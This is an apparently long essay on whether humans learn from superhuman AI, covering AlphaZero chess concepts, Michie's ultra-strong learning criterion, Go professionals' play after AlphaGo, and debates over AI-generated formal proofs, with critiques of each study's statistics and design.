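| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

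Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player. That would match one more puzzle solved out of 16, but the third round had only 15 puzzles.

The players called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". One remarked, even after seeing a solution, that it was a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". In the position where AlphaZero puts its bishop on g5, one player chose the natural square, e3. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in the first round and two of four in the third. Between those rounds, the player explained AlphaZero's queen move to d2 in the concept's other position well, but didn't say what the two positions have in common, which is what a concept is supposed to supply.

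### What the scores can support

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to fit the counts. The total gain was 11 puzzles, and two concepts lost at least one each, so the other eight gained at least 13. Even if those gains were as equal as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32, and the average gain would be less than three standard errors above zero. A cruder check ignores the sizes of the changes. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more of the ten concepts that changed would show gains about one time in 18. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is modest.

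Even if the grandmasters really improved, the concepts might not be the cause. A player who has just watched AlphaZero reject the natural move in several puzzles may distrust the natural move in the next one, whatever its theme. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as priming, and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because the grandmaster study had no control group. Their experiments with weaker copies of AlphaZero did include a control, which used random positions.

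Another weakness is that a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who found an equally good move scored nothing. This could easily have happened, because the researchers hadn't required the best move to be much better than the alternatives. A player might also learn to predict AlphaZero's moves without playing any better.

The study ended with the third round, so it gives no evidence that the players remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a game. Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and that seems right.

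### Michie's criterion

An older standard would have required a control group from the start. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) summarizes three criteria that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1988 for judging programs that learn. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires the program to teach a person what it has learned, and that person must then perform better than someone who studied the same data alone.

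The hardest part of Michie's standard to meet is the comparison with solitary study. A grandmaster who spent hours on a dozen strange positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines might also improve, so only improvement beyond that can be credited to the machine.

Michie and Hayes-Michie argue in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), a report for the US Army, that experts are wrong to believe they can state the rules behind their skill. Experts teach apprentices mostly through a carefully ordered series of examples, which supports the choice to teach grandmasters with positions instead of descriptions. Michie and Hayes-Michie also wanted to build software that could tutor experts in subjects too complicated for anyone to master unaided, and they chose chess endgames to try it on.

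### Two bishops against a knight

A program builds an endgame table by working backwards. It first marks every position in which White has already won. Then it marks each position where White can move to a marked one, and each position where Black must move to a marked one. It repeats this until it finds no new positions to mark, and it records how many moves each win takes.

Sometimes a table like this has a pattern that explains it. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Working backwards shows that the player to move wins with 1, 2 or 3 counters, loses with 4, wins with 5, 6 or 7, and loses with 8. Anyone who sees the pattern no longer needs the table, because the winning move is always to leave a multiple of four.

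In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive setup for the knight in the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, and for more than a century endgame theory treated the ending as a draw. In the 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the full table, which showed that the bishops win almost every position, though the win can take up to 66 moves. Players could then look up the right move in any position, but nobody had a general method for finding it.

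John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending from the table, and researchers then tested him. He reached "at least partial mastery" but couldn't master all of it. The test had only one subject and no comparison group, but it avoided the problem with AlphaZero's answer key. The table shows every winning move, so a player who wins in an unusual way gets full credit.

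The researchers then tried a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They took one of the longest wins from the table and asked 13 grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. Only three answered, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie put the poor response down to awe at the complexity, though the grandmasters may just have been too busy. The task is a good one, since dividing 60 or 70 moves into phases comes close to stating the main idea.

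The table itself needed checking, and the only known way to do that was to build another from scratch and compare the two. When the team moved its programs to a new computer, it found discrepancies between the two systems that took five months to fix.

Other players had more success with other endings. The English grandmaster John Nunn used Thompson's tables to explain more than twenty kinds of endgame in three books published between 1992 and 1995. Finding out how much readers learned from them requires the kind of measurement that Michie had asked for.

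### Rules that helped and rules that hurt

Stephen Muggleton, who had written learning programs for Michie's endgame project, later helped run such measurements. In an early experiment with simple classification tasks, people who read machine-learned rules classified new examples better. For *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then used a game, in which a good move depends on what happens next.

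Their program MIPlain learned to win noughts and crosses and expressed its strategy as logical rules. The rules use the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In ordinary words, they are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you a win in two after the block.

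Suppose X has the top-left corner and O has the top-middle square. X takes the bottom-left corner, which makes a pair in the left column, so O has to block it. X then takes the bottom-right corner, which makes pairs in the bottom row and on the diagonal, and O can block only one of them.

Three trials with noughts and crosses itself showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players capture territories on three islands and win by holding either a whole island or three sources of the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly, but few people notice.

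Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online, who solved 15 positions, trained on nine, and then solved 15 more. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct. Half also got an explanation of the rule in words and pictures, which showed why the other move failed. Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 people whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

The explanations made no difference to wins in one move. For wins in two, the group with explanations did better after training than the group without (*p* = 0.028; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100). For wins in three, the hardest positions, both groups had started level, but the explanations, though correct, made the group that received them worse (*p* = 0.005).

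Ai and colleagues propose that a helpful explanation must save the learner work and be small enough to learn. "Complete a line" fails the first test because a player would do that anyway. They measure size by counting how many strategies of the same length someone could write with the same building blocks. With their building blocks, each additional rule multiplies that number by 32. The full three-move strategy has seven rules. Online participants' descriptions of it covered at most about two of them, and those of a small group of students at most about four. Two rules allow 1,024 strategies, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion.

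The first test makes sense and fits the Robbins proof, where Dahn's swap rule replaced a long substitution with a short step. The numbers in the second test are more doubtful, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from what people wrote about the three-move wins, then used those limits to explain why people did badly on those same wins. Confirming the limits would require a new group of participants.

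After the test, 30 of the online participants and 13 students each explained six of their own moves in writing, and Ai and colleagues graded the explanations. "This move gives me a pair" scored low. A high score required all the parts of the rule in the right order or a correct account of why the move works. For the one-move and two-move wins, 42 of the 45 moves with good explanations were right, compared with 56 of the 127 with poor ones. For the three-move wins, nobody gave a good explanation, yet 49 of the 86 moves were right, even though the researchers had picked wrong and hesitant moves first when choosing which ones to ask about. So a good explanation is strong evidence that someone can play well, but a poor one is only weak evidence that they can't.

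Later work suggests that the order of teaching can help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Muggleton and Schmid found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. But according to the subtitle of *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by a language model "do not yet suffice" for teaching people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing which example to ask about next. Language models have improved since then, but nobody has run a similar test on Claude's commentary on the Riemann proof.

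### Designing a sound test

A test of whether people have learned something from a machine needs a baseline, a control group, unseen cases and a delay, and it needs to ask people to explain what they learned.

The baseline shows what the learners could already do and whether they had room to improve, which many of the noughts and crosses players did not.

The control group is harder to arrange with world champions, because there are so few of them. To distinguish 47 percent correct from 35 percent with an 80 percent chance of success takes about 260 answers per group, or 22 players with 12 puzzles each. It takes even more if some players are stronger than others. A researcher with fewer players can let them serve as controls for each other. Suppose that Anna studies concept 1 and Boris studies concept 2, and both solve puzzles on both concepts before and after. Here are some invented scores,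 out of 12:

| Player | Concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 (studied) | 3 | 7 |
| Anna | 2 (not studied) | 3 | 5 |
| Boris | 1 (not studied) | 3 | 5 |
| Boris | 2 (studied) | 3 | 7 |

Both players solved two more puzzles on the concept they hadn't studied. That gain must come from practice, priming or easier puzzles, so the lesson accounts for only two of the four extra puzzles they solved on the concept they had studied. Schut and colleagues could have run this test with the same four grandmasters, though each would have had to solve more puzzles. The two concepts should be unrelated, because the weaker copies of AlphaZero that learned one concept also improved on concepts linked to it. To meet Michie's criterion, a further group should study the same positions without the machine's lines.

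Unseen test cases have to differ from the training material in more than appearance. The final positions in the Island Game were rotated and flipped versions of the first ones, which is fair to both groups but doesn't show how well the skill transfers to different positions. Some of the new cases should look suited to the idea even though it doesn't work there, such as a position where provoking the pawn to h6 gains nothing. A learner who has picked up only "play the surprising move" will fail these. Where no endgame table exists, scoring should credit any move that a long search by an independent engine rates about as highly as the best one.

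A second test after about a month, using new positions, shows what people have retained. Researchers can track retention over years using records of later games, as they have done with Go professionals.

Finally, the learners should explain their choices before they see the answers. Graders who don't know each learner's group can mark the explanations. A more direct check is to give the explanations to new learners and see whether they improve. The same design works for proofs. One group of readers could study EQP's twelve equations and another Dahn's version, and both would then try to derive an equation that neither text contains. Each reader would then write a page for someone who has seen neither proof, and the researchers would test that person.

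## What Go professionals learned after AlphaGo

Go professionals studied AlphaGo's games without lessons designed for them, and there was no control group. But professionals play thousands of recorded games a year, and tournament rules forbid them to consult a computer during play, so any improvement in those games has to come from what they learned beforehand. Researchers have analyzed millions of moves from these games to find out how much players learned, and whether they learned the reasons behind the moves or only the moves themselves.

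### What players could see, and when

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in five private games, and Lee Sedol a few months later. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that Fan said the games made him see Go "completely differently", and that his world ranking then climbed. Lee said the match made him realize he had to study more. At first there was little to study, because DeepMind released AlphaGo's moves but not the program.

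| Date | Event | What players could study |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | The moves of five games |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | A stronger AlphaGo wins 60 fast online games against professionals | The moves of those games |
| February 2017 | Leela, a free program, adopts deep learning | An engine's opinion of any position |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind publishes 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself | The moves of those games |
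| October 25, 2017 | Leela Zero, a free engine that follows AlphaGo's later self-play design, comes out | A much stronger engine's opinion of any position |

A free engine's moves come without explanations, as AlphaGo's did, but a player can compare the engine's ratings of several moves, try one of her own, and see how the engine would respond.

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, has studied with AI since 2017. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes him on the change. Professionals used to replay a finished game together and argue about which move had been the mistake. Once engines could show the chance of winning after every move, he said, "this replay and discussion by players became almost meaningless". Those arguments had also required players to put their reasons into words.

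### An invasion that used to look bad

The early 3-3 invasion is probably the best-known opening idea that professionals changed their minds about. Players often start with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point. Teachers used to warn against doing this early because the invader gets a small corner, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing a nearly empty board, where a wall should be most useful. But AlphaGo invaded very early in some of its online games, and professionals soon began to do the same.

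In the diagram below, `O` is White and `X` is Black. White started at D4. Black invaded at C3, White blocked at D3, Black extended to C4 and White extended to D5.

```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  O  .  .
4  .  .  X  O  .  .
3  .  .  X  O  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F
```

A standard continuation was for Black to play D2, underneath White's blocking stone. White stops the advance at E2, Black connects at C2, and White fills the gap at E3:

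```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  O  .  .
4  .  .  X  O  .  .
3  .  .  X  O  O  .
2  .  .  X  X  O  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F
```

Engines usually have Black leave out these four moves. Players now commonly say this is because the exchange helps White more. Black gains a few points and a safer corner, but White's wall becomes solid. Without E2 and E3, the lower end of the wall is open. Black can later play along the bottom to reduce White's territory or harass the wall, so White may have to use a move to defend it. Players used to compare Black's small corner with White's strong wall, but part of the wall's strength came from moves that Black didn't need to make.

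People came up with this explanation for the engine's moves and estimates. Players can also use it to predict that the invasion should be less attractive when White already has stones along the side that the wall faces, because the wall and those stones would work together. If White later threatens to kill the corner, Black may need D2 and C2 after all, which someone who had only memorized "leave out D2" would miss.

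### Seventy-one years of moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, March 2023) is the largest study of how professional play changed. It examined more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, or 58 billion in all.

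The measure of quality compares the player's move with the engine's choice in the same position. If KataGo gives its own move a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's move 51.5 percent, the player's move scores 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. The average score stayed almost flat for 66 years and began to climb after 2016 and 2017. Allowing for differences between players and between stages of the opening, an ordinary move improved by about 0.6 points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the total gain is roughly 18 percentage points of win probability against an opponent who has not improved.

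A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, the score is 60 − 10 = 50. After 2016 and 2017, scores rose sharply because players were leaving known sequences earlier, even though scores should fall over time as a growing archive leaves fewer new sequences to find.

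Shin and colleagues suggest that the engines prompted players to try new moves and that this may have improved their play. Their own regression gives only limited support to that idea:

| Average quality, in percentage points | Ordinary moves | First new move of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Before the engines, compared with ordinary moves | 0 | −0.61 |
| Gain after the engines | +0.60 | +1.11 |
| After the engines, compared with ordinary moves | 0 | −0.09 |

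New moves improved more than known moves after the engines arrived, but they started out worse and only caught up. Scientific American reports that they then contributed more to quality than known moves did, which is right about the gain but not about the level. Each game also has only one first new move, so these moves account for about 3 percent of the total improvement and can't be its main source. The rise in novelty may still be a sign that players had dropped old habits. Shin and colleagues leave the cause open, but Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that human play improved "due to the creative moves taken by superhuman AI".

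### Did players need the analysis or only the moves?

The period between the Lee Sedol match and the release of Leela Zero lets researchers compare watching an engine with querying one. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. A peer-reviewed version, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), followed.

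In the 19 months after the Lee Sedol match, when most of the material available to study was AlphaGo's moves, the quality of human play hardly changed. It improved markedly after Leela Zero came out. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could observe the machine's "reasoning process". But a free engine like Leela Zero gives a number for each move and a likely continuation, which is closer to a set of answers than to reasoning.

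The free engines also gave professionals more to study. Before, they had a little over a hundred published AlphaGo games. Afterwards they could generate as many positions as they wanted, including ones from their own games that had gone wrong. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing the analysis from the benefit of having far more material.

Some Korean professionals were doing military service when the engines became available and could not study with them, and their play did not improve. Of all the groups in the Go studies, they are the closest to a control group without engine access. Their results make it unlikely that a change in tournament conditions or in the scoring engine caused the general improvement. But conscripts also have less time for Go of any kind, so the results don't show that lack of engine access was the only reason they did not improve.

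### Who gained, and when in the game

Choi and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in the Strategic Management Journal in 2025, compared professional play before and after February 2017, when a version of Leela was released that they regard as the first public program better than the best professionals. They scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move Leela Zero could find. Afterwards the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent. Moves that lost 10 points or more became a third less frequent.

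The gain built up slowly. In the version of the model that allows for a trend, the improvement over the earlier trend was about 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017, 0.39 points by the last quarter of that year, when Leela Zero appeared, and 1.31 points by the end of 2019. This slow growth may be why the Korean study found so little change before Leela Zero, and it means that any single release date only roughly marks when the change happened.

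Some groups improved more than others:

- **Age.** Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older ones. Their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1 to 58.5 percent.
- **Country.** Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had played no match and drew far less public interest.
- **Strength.** The weakest professionals reduced their losses by up to 49.3 percent, and the strongest by up to 44.8 percent.

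Older players and Japanese players used engines too, so the comparisons probably understate the effect. Choi and colleagues had no records of how much any individual player had studied with an engine.

The improvement was concentrated in the opening. Younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. That makes about 6.1 points in the first 30 moves and 9 points in all 180, which leaves 2.9 points for the other 150 moves, or about 0.02 per move. In the study of Korean professionals, play also improved in moves 1 to 50 but did not visibly change in moves 51 to 140.

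Professionals lose the most compared with an engine in the middle of the game, so they have the most room to improve there, but middle-game positions seldom repeat. Choi and colleagues argue that engines help most in the opening because players are most uncertain there. A simpler possibility is that players can prepare an opening at home and meet it again the following week.

### Chess computers as training partners

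Chess computers helped some players improve decades before AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues summarize a 2023 study in which Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka followed about 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000. Commercial chess computers became available in Western Europe in 1977 but reached Soviet players only in 1989, so the researchers could compare players with and without access. Access improved results only for players who were weaker than the computers.

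Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to practice. Good human opponents were scarce, but a computer was always available. It was an imperfect substitute because it did not make human mistakes. It also showed only its move, without estimating the winning chances or giving alternatives.

In Go, Choi and colleagues looked for a similar effect from the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program that dated from about 2006. They found no improvement in professional play. That fits the chess result, since all these professionals were stronger than the program, the top ones by a wide margin. The finding also suggests that extra practice games did not produce the later gains. By 2018, players could use engines to see which of their own habits were wrong.

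### Memory or understanding?

The rise in quality could come from players memorizing the engines' moves. In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 60. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could not have memorized the game as a whole. Quality still rose, clearly so up to about move 50.
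- They looked at moves made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's choice. Those improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that an engine had played against itself, dated as if they had come before AlphaGo, so that a human who copied one of these sequences would no longer count as original. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results rule out players simply reciting whole games, but they are weaker evidence against memorizing parts of games. A player can learn a sequence for one corner of the board without knowing what will happen in the other three. If she has memorized ten corner sequences, she can combine them across the four corners to make 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 different boards, even before counting the order in which she plays the corners. Most of those boards would be new to the database, though she had memorized every part of them. Engines also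 show how to answer an opponent's inferior moves, so she could have prepared some of those replies too.

There is good evidence that corner play now depends on a small stock of sequences. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting first broke out. In the 3-3 invasion above, the old continuation reaches eight moves at C2, counting White's stone at D4. The sequences that dominated before 2017 quickly fell out of use. One that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7 percent of the total shortly after the engines arrived.

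The four most popular sequences together made up 8 to 13 percent of play for about 15 years, and then their share rose to as much as 37 percent. Choi and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the sequences' shares. It rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally popular sequences, to about 0.05, the value for 20.

This is consistent with the rise in novelty, because professionals abandoned the old sequences at the same time. Their games differed more from earlier games while becoming more similar to one another. They also spent less time on the corner sequences and more on the later part of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the corners at home.

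The strongest players converged the most on the same sequences. In 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8 percent of those chosen by the strongest tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those chosen by the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues think the strongest players adopted these sequences more because they are better at working out why an engine's move is good. That may be true, but using a sequence more often is not evidence that a player knows why it works. Strong players also have more reason to prepare, because their opponents have prepared too.

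Few studies have tested whether professionals understand the new moves or have only memorized them. No study asked professionals to explain a move before they saw the engine's evaluation, or checked whether their students could use the idea behind it. Part of the gain very likely goes beyond memory. A player who has memorized ten corner sequences still has to choose the one that suits the rest of the board, and the quality of play rose in moves 21 to 50, where that choice begins to matter.

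### An engine as the judge

The quality scores all come from the same kind of engine that the players were learning from, so players who adopt the moves it rates highly will score better even where its ratings are wrong. The ring attack showed that several Go engines can share an error. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary openings, which resemble the positions that arise in engines' self-play.

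A cheating case shows both the use and the limits of such a score. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used a program during an online tournament match, and she later confessed. Shin and colleagues scored the first 50 moves of each of her games. Her moves lost 1.02 percentage points on average in that match and 2.35 points in her other 51 games. The score was able to separate the two, but even with a program's help she lost about a point per move. She may not have followed the program every time, or its choices may have differed from those of the engine used for scoring. If engines do differ this much, a move that a player memorized from one engine can be mistaken for her own idea when checked against another. This weakens the memory test that removed only KataGo's choices.

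The game results don't depend on any engine's evaluations, and the younger players' better record against older ones suggests that at least some of the gain is real. But results can't measure the whole profession's progress, because every win for one professional is a loss for another.

### Harder positions

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on style. It measures how entangled the positions are in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers used KataGo to estimate who was likely to end up with each point on the board, added a random stone, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. From many such trials they calculated a single number, called tension, which is high when one move can affect the fate of several groups.

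Tension in professional games peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed well above its old level, closer to that of strong engines. General improvement doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but Crazy Stone's 2015 release brought no measurable gain, so the first part of the rise probably had other causes. Professionals also did not copy the programs in every respect. They now play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than earlier professionals did, whereas the mixed group of tournament programs that Cerioli and colleagues examined does the opposite.

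The paper's title claims more than its measurements can show. Professionals now get into more complicated positions, but handling those positions well is a separate skill. Their error rate still climbs through the late middle game when the outcome is undecided, while the tournament programs' errors stay low.

The two findings about the middle game may be compatible, however. Korean professionals played moves 51 to 140 no better after the engines appeared than before. If their positions had become more difficult, playing them equally well would be an improvement that the quality score does not measure. Comparing human errors in equally difficult positions from before and after 2016 would test this.

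## When checking first and understanding later is a workable order

Go professionals took up the early 3-3 invasion before anyone could explain it, and the worst they risked was losing a game. In 2026 mathematicians argued about whether checking first and understanding later also suits theorems. Leonardo de Moura thinks it does. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes a series of interviews, held before Alpöge's announcement, in which the interviewer asked each guest how they would feel if an AI model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and no human could understand. De Moura called this a great achievement even if nobody understood the proof at first, provided people had good reason to be confident in it. Other mathematicians are much less comfortable. On September 11, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes manuscript, 25 Fields Medalists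 signed a declaration against the race to solve famous problems with AI.

Anyone who defends check-then-understand relies on five premises:

1. People can settle whether a result is correct without understanding it.
2. Using the result requires only that it is correct.
3. The thing they checked will be there to study later.
4. That study will succeed at a bearable cost.
5. Nothing harmful happens in the meantime.

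### Settling correctness without understanding

This premise holds up well for formal proofs. Several independent kernels accepted Alpöge's proof when nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. People did have to understand the statement, but it is only a few lines on top of Mathlib's definitions.

Trying to understand a proof first doesn't always settle whether it is correct, either. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts the case of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

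The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to this kind of trust long before Lean existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that a written proof gives people little confidence by itself. Confidence grows as other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, because any of these can expose a mistake. They predicted that formal verifications of computer programs would be too long and dull for anyone to do this with them.

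De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right about how dull such proofs would be. But social checking can miss a mistake for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Proof checkers have mostly moved the social process to the kernels and Mathlib's definitions, which people now argue about, reuse and rewrite. When volunteers derived Robin's inequality from Alpöge's theorem, they were testing Mathlib's definition by using it, the kind of test De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind.

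Part of their objection still stands. They were writing about programs, and the specification of a real program can be as long and messy as the program itself. Even after a proof that the program meets its specification, people still have to worry about whether the specification is right. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because its famous statements are short.

Results without a certificate are different. On October 26 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of modern physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists was withholding the 1,147-page proof until its members were convinced. Outsiders had nothing to read or run through a kernel, so for them the result was still only a claim. Game engines don't come with certificates either, and the attacks on KataGo showed that a nearly perfect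 record guarantees little.

### Using a result without knowing why it holds

Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and a founding member of Axiom Math, told the same interviewer that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Each proves a statement of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then so is this". To remove the "if", a reader needs to know only that the hypothesis is true. The four-colour theorem has been useful in the same way. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used it to settle the next case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the theorem to networks that cannot be drawn on a flat page without crossings.

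Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends this practice in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, he argues, so building on formally verified machine proofs gives them more tools. Buzzard notes in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands one part, and that nobody understands the whole. But a reader stuck on any page of such a paper can find somebody to ask, whereas when Alpöge released his proof, nobody could have answered questions about large parts of it.

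Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, rejects the premise that a mathematical answer can be neatly separated from the understanding behind it. The paper's title, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, borrows a programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Cohn thinks that people who lack the understanding usually ask the wrong question, so an answer without that understanding is unlikely to be the one they need.

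The Navier–Stokes result fits his description well. People looking for a blow-up with no outside force can't tell from the theorem alone whether OpenAI's method has any chance of producing one, so somebody has to read the proof.

But Cohn's claim is too strong for the papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis, which had already worked out exactly what they needed, and for Cao, Chi and Nie, who built on OpenAI's flow without needing to know how it works. Knowing that a theorem is correct is enough for someone who needs it exactly as stated, but seldom for someone who needs something close to it.

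A Go move is harder to use without understanding it than a theorem is, because a theorem stays true whoever cites it. A player who invades at the 3-3 point on an engine's advice has to find the follow-up moves herself, and if she can't, the invasion may leave her worse off than an ordinary move would have.

### Keeping the object open to study

Nobody can study a proof or network later if they can't get access to it. The Yang–Mills proof was unavailable at the end of October, and AlphaZero's network still is. A missing licence or a 21-hour compile also deters people, but does less damage.

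Even a published proof may leave out what a reader needs. Buzzard joked in an interview about pressing a button and getting a billion lines that define one function or number after another without giving a reason. Tao points out that human authors can help readers by describing their false starts and the times they were stuck. AI tools reveal little about how they found a proof, especially when the company that owns the model keeps its workings secret.

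David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about the subject, thinks that verifying AI proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians get out of them, according to Physics World. Anyone can still write an explanation to go with the code, so the loss comes from releasing the code alone, not from checking the proof. Alpöge released only the code and a short note, but Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that he felt guilty about giving people a result with no explanation. He thought it would be wrong to publish an unreadable AI text, and he promised to write the proof up properly.

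De Moura expects researchers to divide a long proof and study it piece by piece. Experience with the Riemann proof partly supports him, because volunteers could separate the final argument from the mass of supporting theory. But much of the waste was invisible to anyone studying one file at a time, and Sernau's group found it only after unrolling the whole proof.

### Fifty years of the four-colour theorem

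Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. Tao said in an interview that, fifty years later, mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof.

The proof does have a strategy. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, counting the outside region as a country, then adding up 6 minus the number of neighbours for every country always gives 12. So some country has fewer than six neighbours. Shrinking that country to a point leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. If the missing country had three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over for it, and the original map didn't need five.

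With four neighbours, there is a problem only if they use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around the country. Kempe followed the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it forms a ring with the missing country that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue and yellow chain from the blue neighbour can't cross the ring, so swapping blue and yellow along that chain frees blue for the missing country.

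For a country with five neighbours, Kempe needed two colour swaps at once, and Heawood found a map on which the two swaps interfere. Appel and Haken replaced this case with a long list of larger patterns. Any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these patterns, and each allows a similar recolouring argument. A computer checked the recolouring for 1,476 patterns.

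In 1997 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas reduced the list of patterns in the proof of the four colour theorem to 633, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had written a formal proof. Neither result explains why a finite list should exist at all. A student can learn the proof's strategy in an afternoon and say where Kempe's argument breaks, so she understands more than a reader of EQP's proof does. But she can't say why the theorem is true, except that the list worked.

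William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the 1976 proof was controversial because people wanted a proof they could understand, even though they had few doubts about the theorem. He judged mathematicians by whether their work helped other people understand and think about mathematics better, not by how many theorems they proved. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, draws on this view to argue that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, which was always a by-product of the work.

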